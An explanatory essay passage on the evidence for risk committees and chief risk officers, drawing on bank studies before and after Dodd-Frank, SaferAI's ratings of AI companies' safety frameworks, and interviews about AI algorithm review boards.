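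On paper, few AI companies divide the powers like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports SaferAI's scores for twelve companies' frameworks on each kind of holder. Only G42, an Emirati company, had a formal risk committee of managers. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and only Anthropic clearly had an oversight body besides its board. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored highest for oversight by directors. The other eight companies scored 25% or less on all four kinds of holder.

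### What happened at banks with stronger risk functions

Banks have disclosed enough about their risk officers and committees for economists to compare these arrangements with the banks' losses. Ellul and Yerramilli used six facts about each bank to build an index of how strong its risk function was. They recorded whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded whether any independent member of the directors' risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

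They compared the index with several outcomes, mainly "tail risk", which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. Banks with a stronger risk function in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation above the average, and so stronger than roughly five in six of its peers, had 10.6% lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. Its return on assets was higher by 89% of the average. That figure is presumably so large because average profits were so low in those years.

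From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index went with tail risk that was 5.4% lower, or 13.2% lower when the economists compared each bank with itself in other years. This means the typical fall on a bad day was about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The reduction is useful, but banks with strong risk functions still had bad days.

Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk functions, including committees, so smaller losses at banks with strong committees do not show that the committees work. Suppose 50 cautious banks lose 4% on a bad day and 50 bold ones lose 5%, with or without a strong committee. If 40 of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones have a strong committee, the banks with one lose 4.2% on average, one-eighth less than the 4.8% the others lose.

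Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that a bank's culture shapes both the risks it takes and the controls it sets up. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did.

Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a permanent attitude to risk, but not the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a frightened new chief executive cuts risky trading and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address this, the economists used a change from outside the bank, which was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Stronger risk functions were still linked with lower tail risk. The method has a weakness, because Congress loosened the limits on banks' activities in 1999, and that could have affected banks of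 similar size in similar ways. The economists conclude only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

The study doesn't settle whether the officer or the committee mattered more. During the crisis, fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were linked mainly to an experienced and active committee, while higher profits were linked to a well-paid risk officer. Over the longer period, only the officer's pay was linked to results. When the economists compared each bank with itself over time, neither the officer's pay nor the committee was.

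### What happened when the law required committees

A law that requires banks to have a committee is a better test, because the banks it affects didn't choose one out of caution. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. The banks had until 2015 to comply.

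Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had no committee or officer when the law passed with banks that already had them. If the new committees reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to create them. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, the economists compared the years up to 2010 with those from 2013 on, leaving out the years in between. They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, reasoning that a bank with $11 billion is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law applies to it.

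*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) concludes that requiring banks to have these committees and officers had no significant effect on risk. Across 120 versions of the analysis, which used five measures of risk and data from 2005 to 2018, the new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in the rest. If the study used the usual 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, which is close to the share of favourable results. The unfavourable results are more common than that, but the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so a quirk in the data could affect many of them at once.

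This could have several explanations other than committees being useless. Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the economists works, suggests that other parts of risk management may matter more, or that the banks that stood to benefit from a committee already had one. A bank that trusts its new committee might also choose, sensibly, to take more risk, which could make its share price more volatile even if nothing had gone wrong.

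The comparison is also imperfect because the same law brought in stress tests and limits on trading. The 2019 paper found strong evidence that risk fell at banks after the law passed. If these other rules had more effect on the banks that already had committees, they could hide a benefit from the new committees. The economists accept that other parts of the law might have hidden any effect of the committees.

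The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a risk function was, while the Dodd-Frank studies measured whether a bank had created a committee or appointed an officer. Under the law, every committee member was supposed to understand risk management, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found it impossible to judge this objectively from public documents. A bank whose committee never challenged anyone could therefore still meet every requirement that outsiders could check. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Hines and Peters, who studied financial institutions that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

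A regulator that requires every institution to have a model risk committee, as the UAE's central bank does, should therefore not expect the requirement alone to reduce losses. Share prices are also a poor guide to some of the most important harms from AI, since investors may never notice if a bank's loan model wrongly turns away 600 people a year.

### Evidence on AI committees

There is much less evidence on committees that review AI. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in 2023. Eight of them worked with a review board, including everyone from the health sector and financial companies.

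Three of the eight boards, one each in government, technology and health, had no power to make decisions, and the government board met quarterly. Of the five that could make decisions, one health board decided by majority vote, another required unanimity, and a third left the decision to its co-chairs. Both finance boards worked by consensus, without meeting in person. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else.

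Most interviewees whose organisations had no board liked the idea, and only one, from a small organisation, didn't. Hadley and colleagues suggest that boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern its own AI. That is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but they recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability and others through earlier interviewees, so the group probably thinks better of review boards than most engineers do. Nobody compared outcomes for patients or customers with and without a board.

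The three lines model has the same problem, although companies have used it for much longer. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence covered only internal audit. Heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany reported that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but an audit might reassure managers without reducing the risk.

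Better evidence on AI committees would require something like the Dodd-Frank comparison. If a health system introduced review boards at half of its hospitals a year before the rest, researchers could compare how many faulty tools each group put into use and how quickly staff withdrew them. The hospitals would need to count faults the same way before and after the boards began, which few boards seem ready to do. Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe, two had no stated measure of success and two had yet to choose one. One health board counted its approvals and the problems it caught before release, and a finance board counted overdue findings. The other finance board judged itself by the absence of public failures, which a bank without a board could also achieve by luck.
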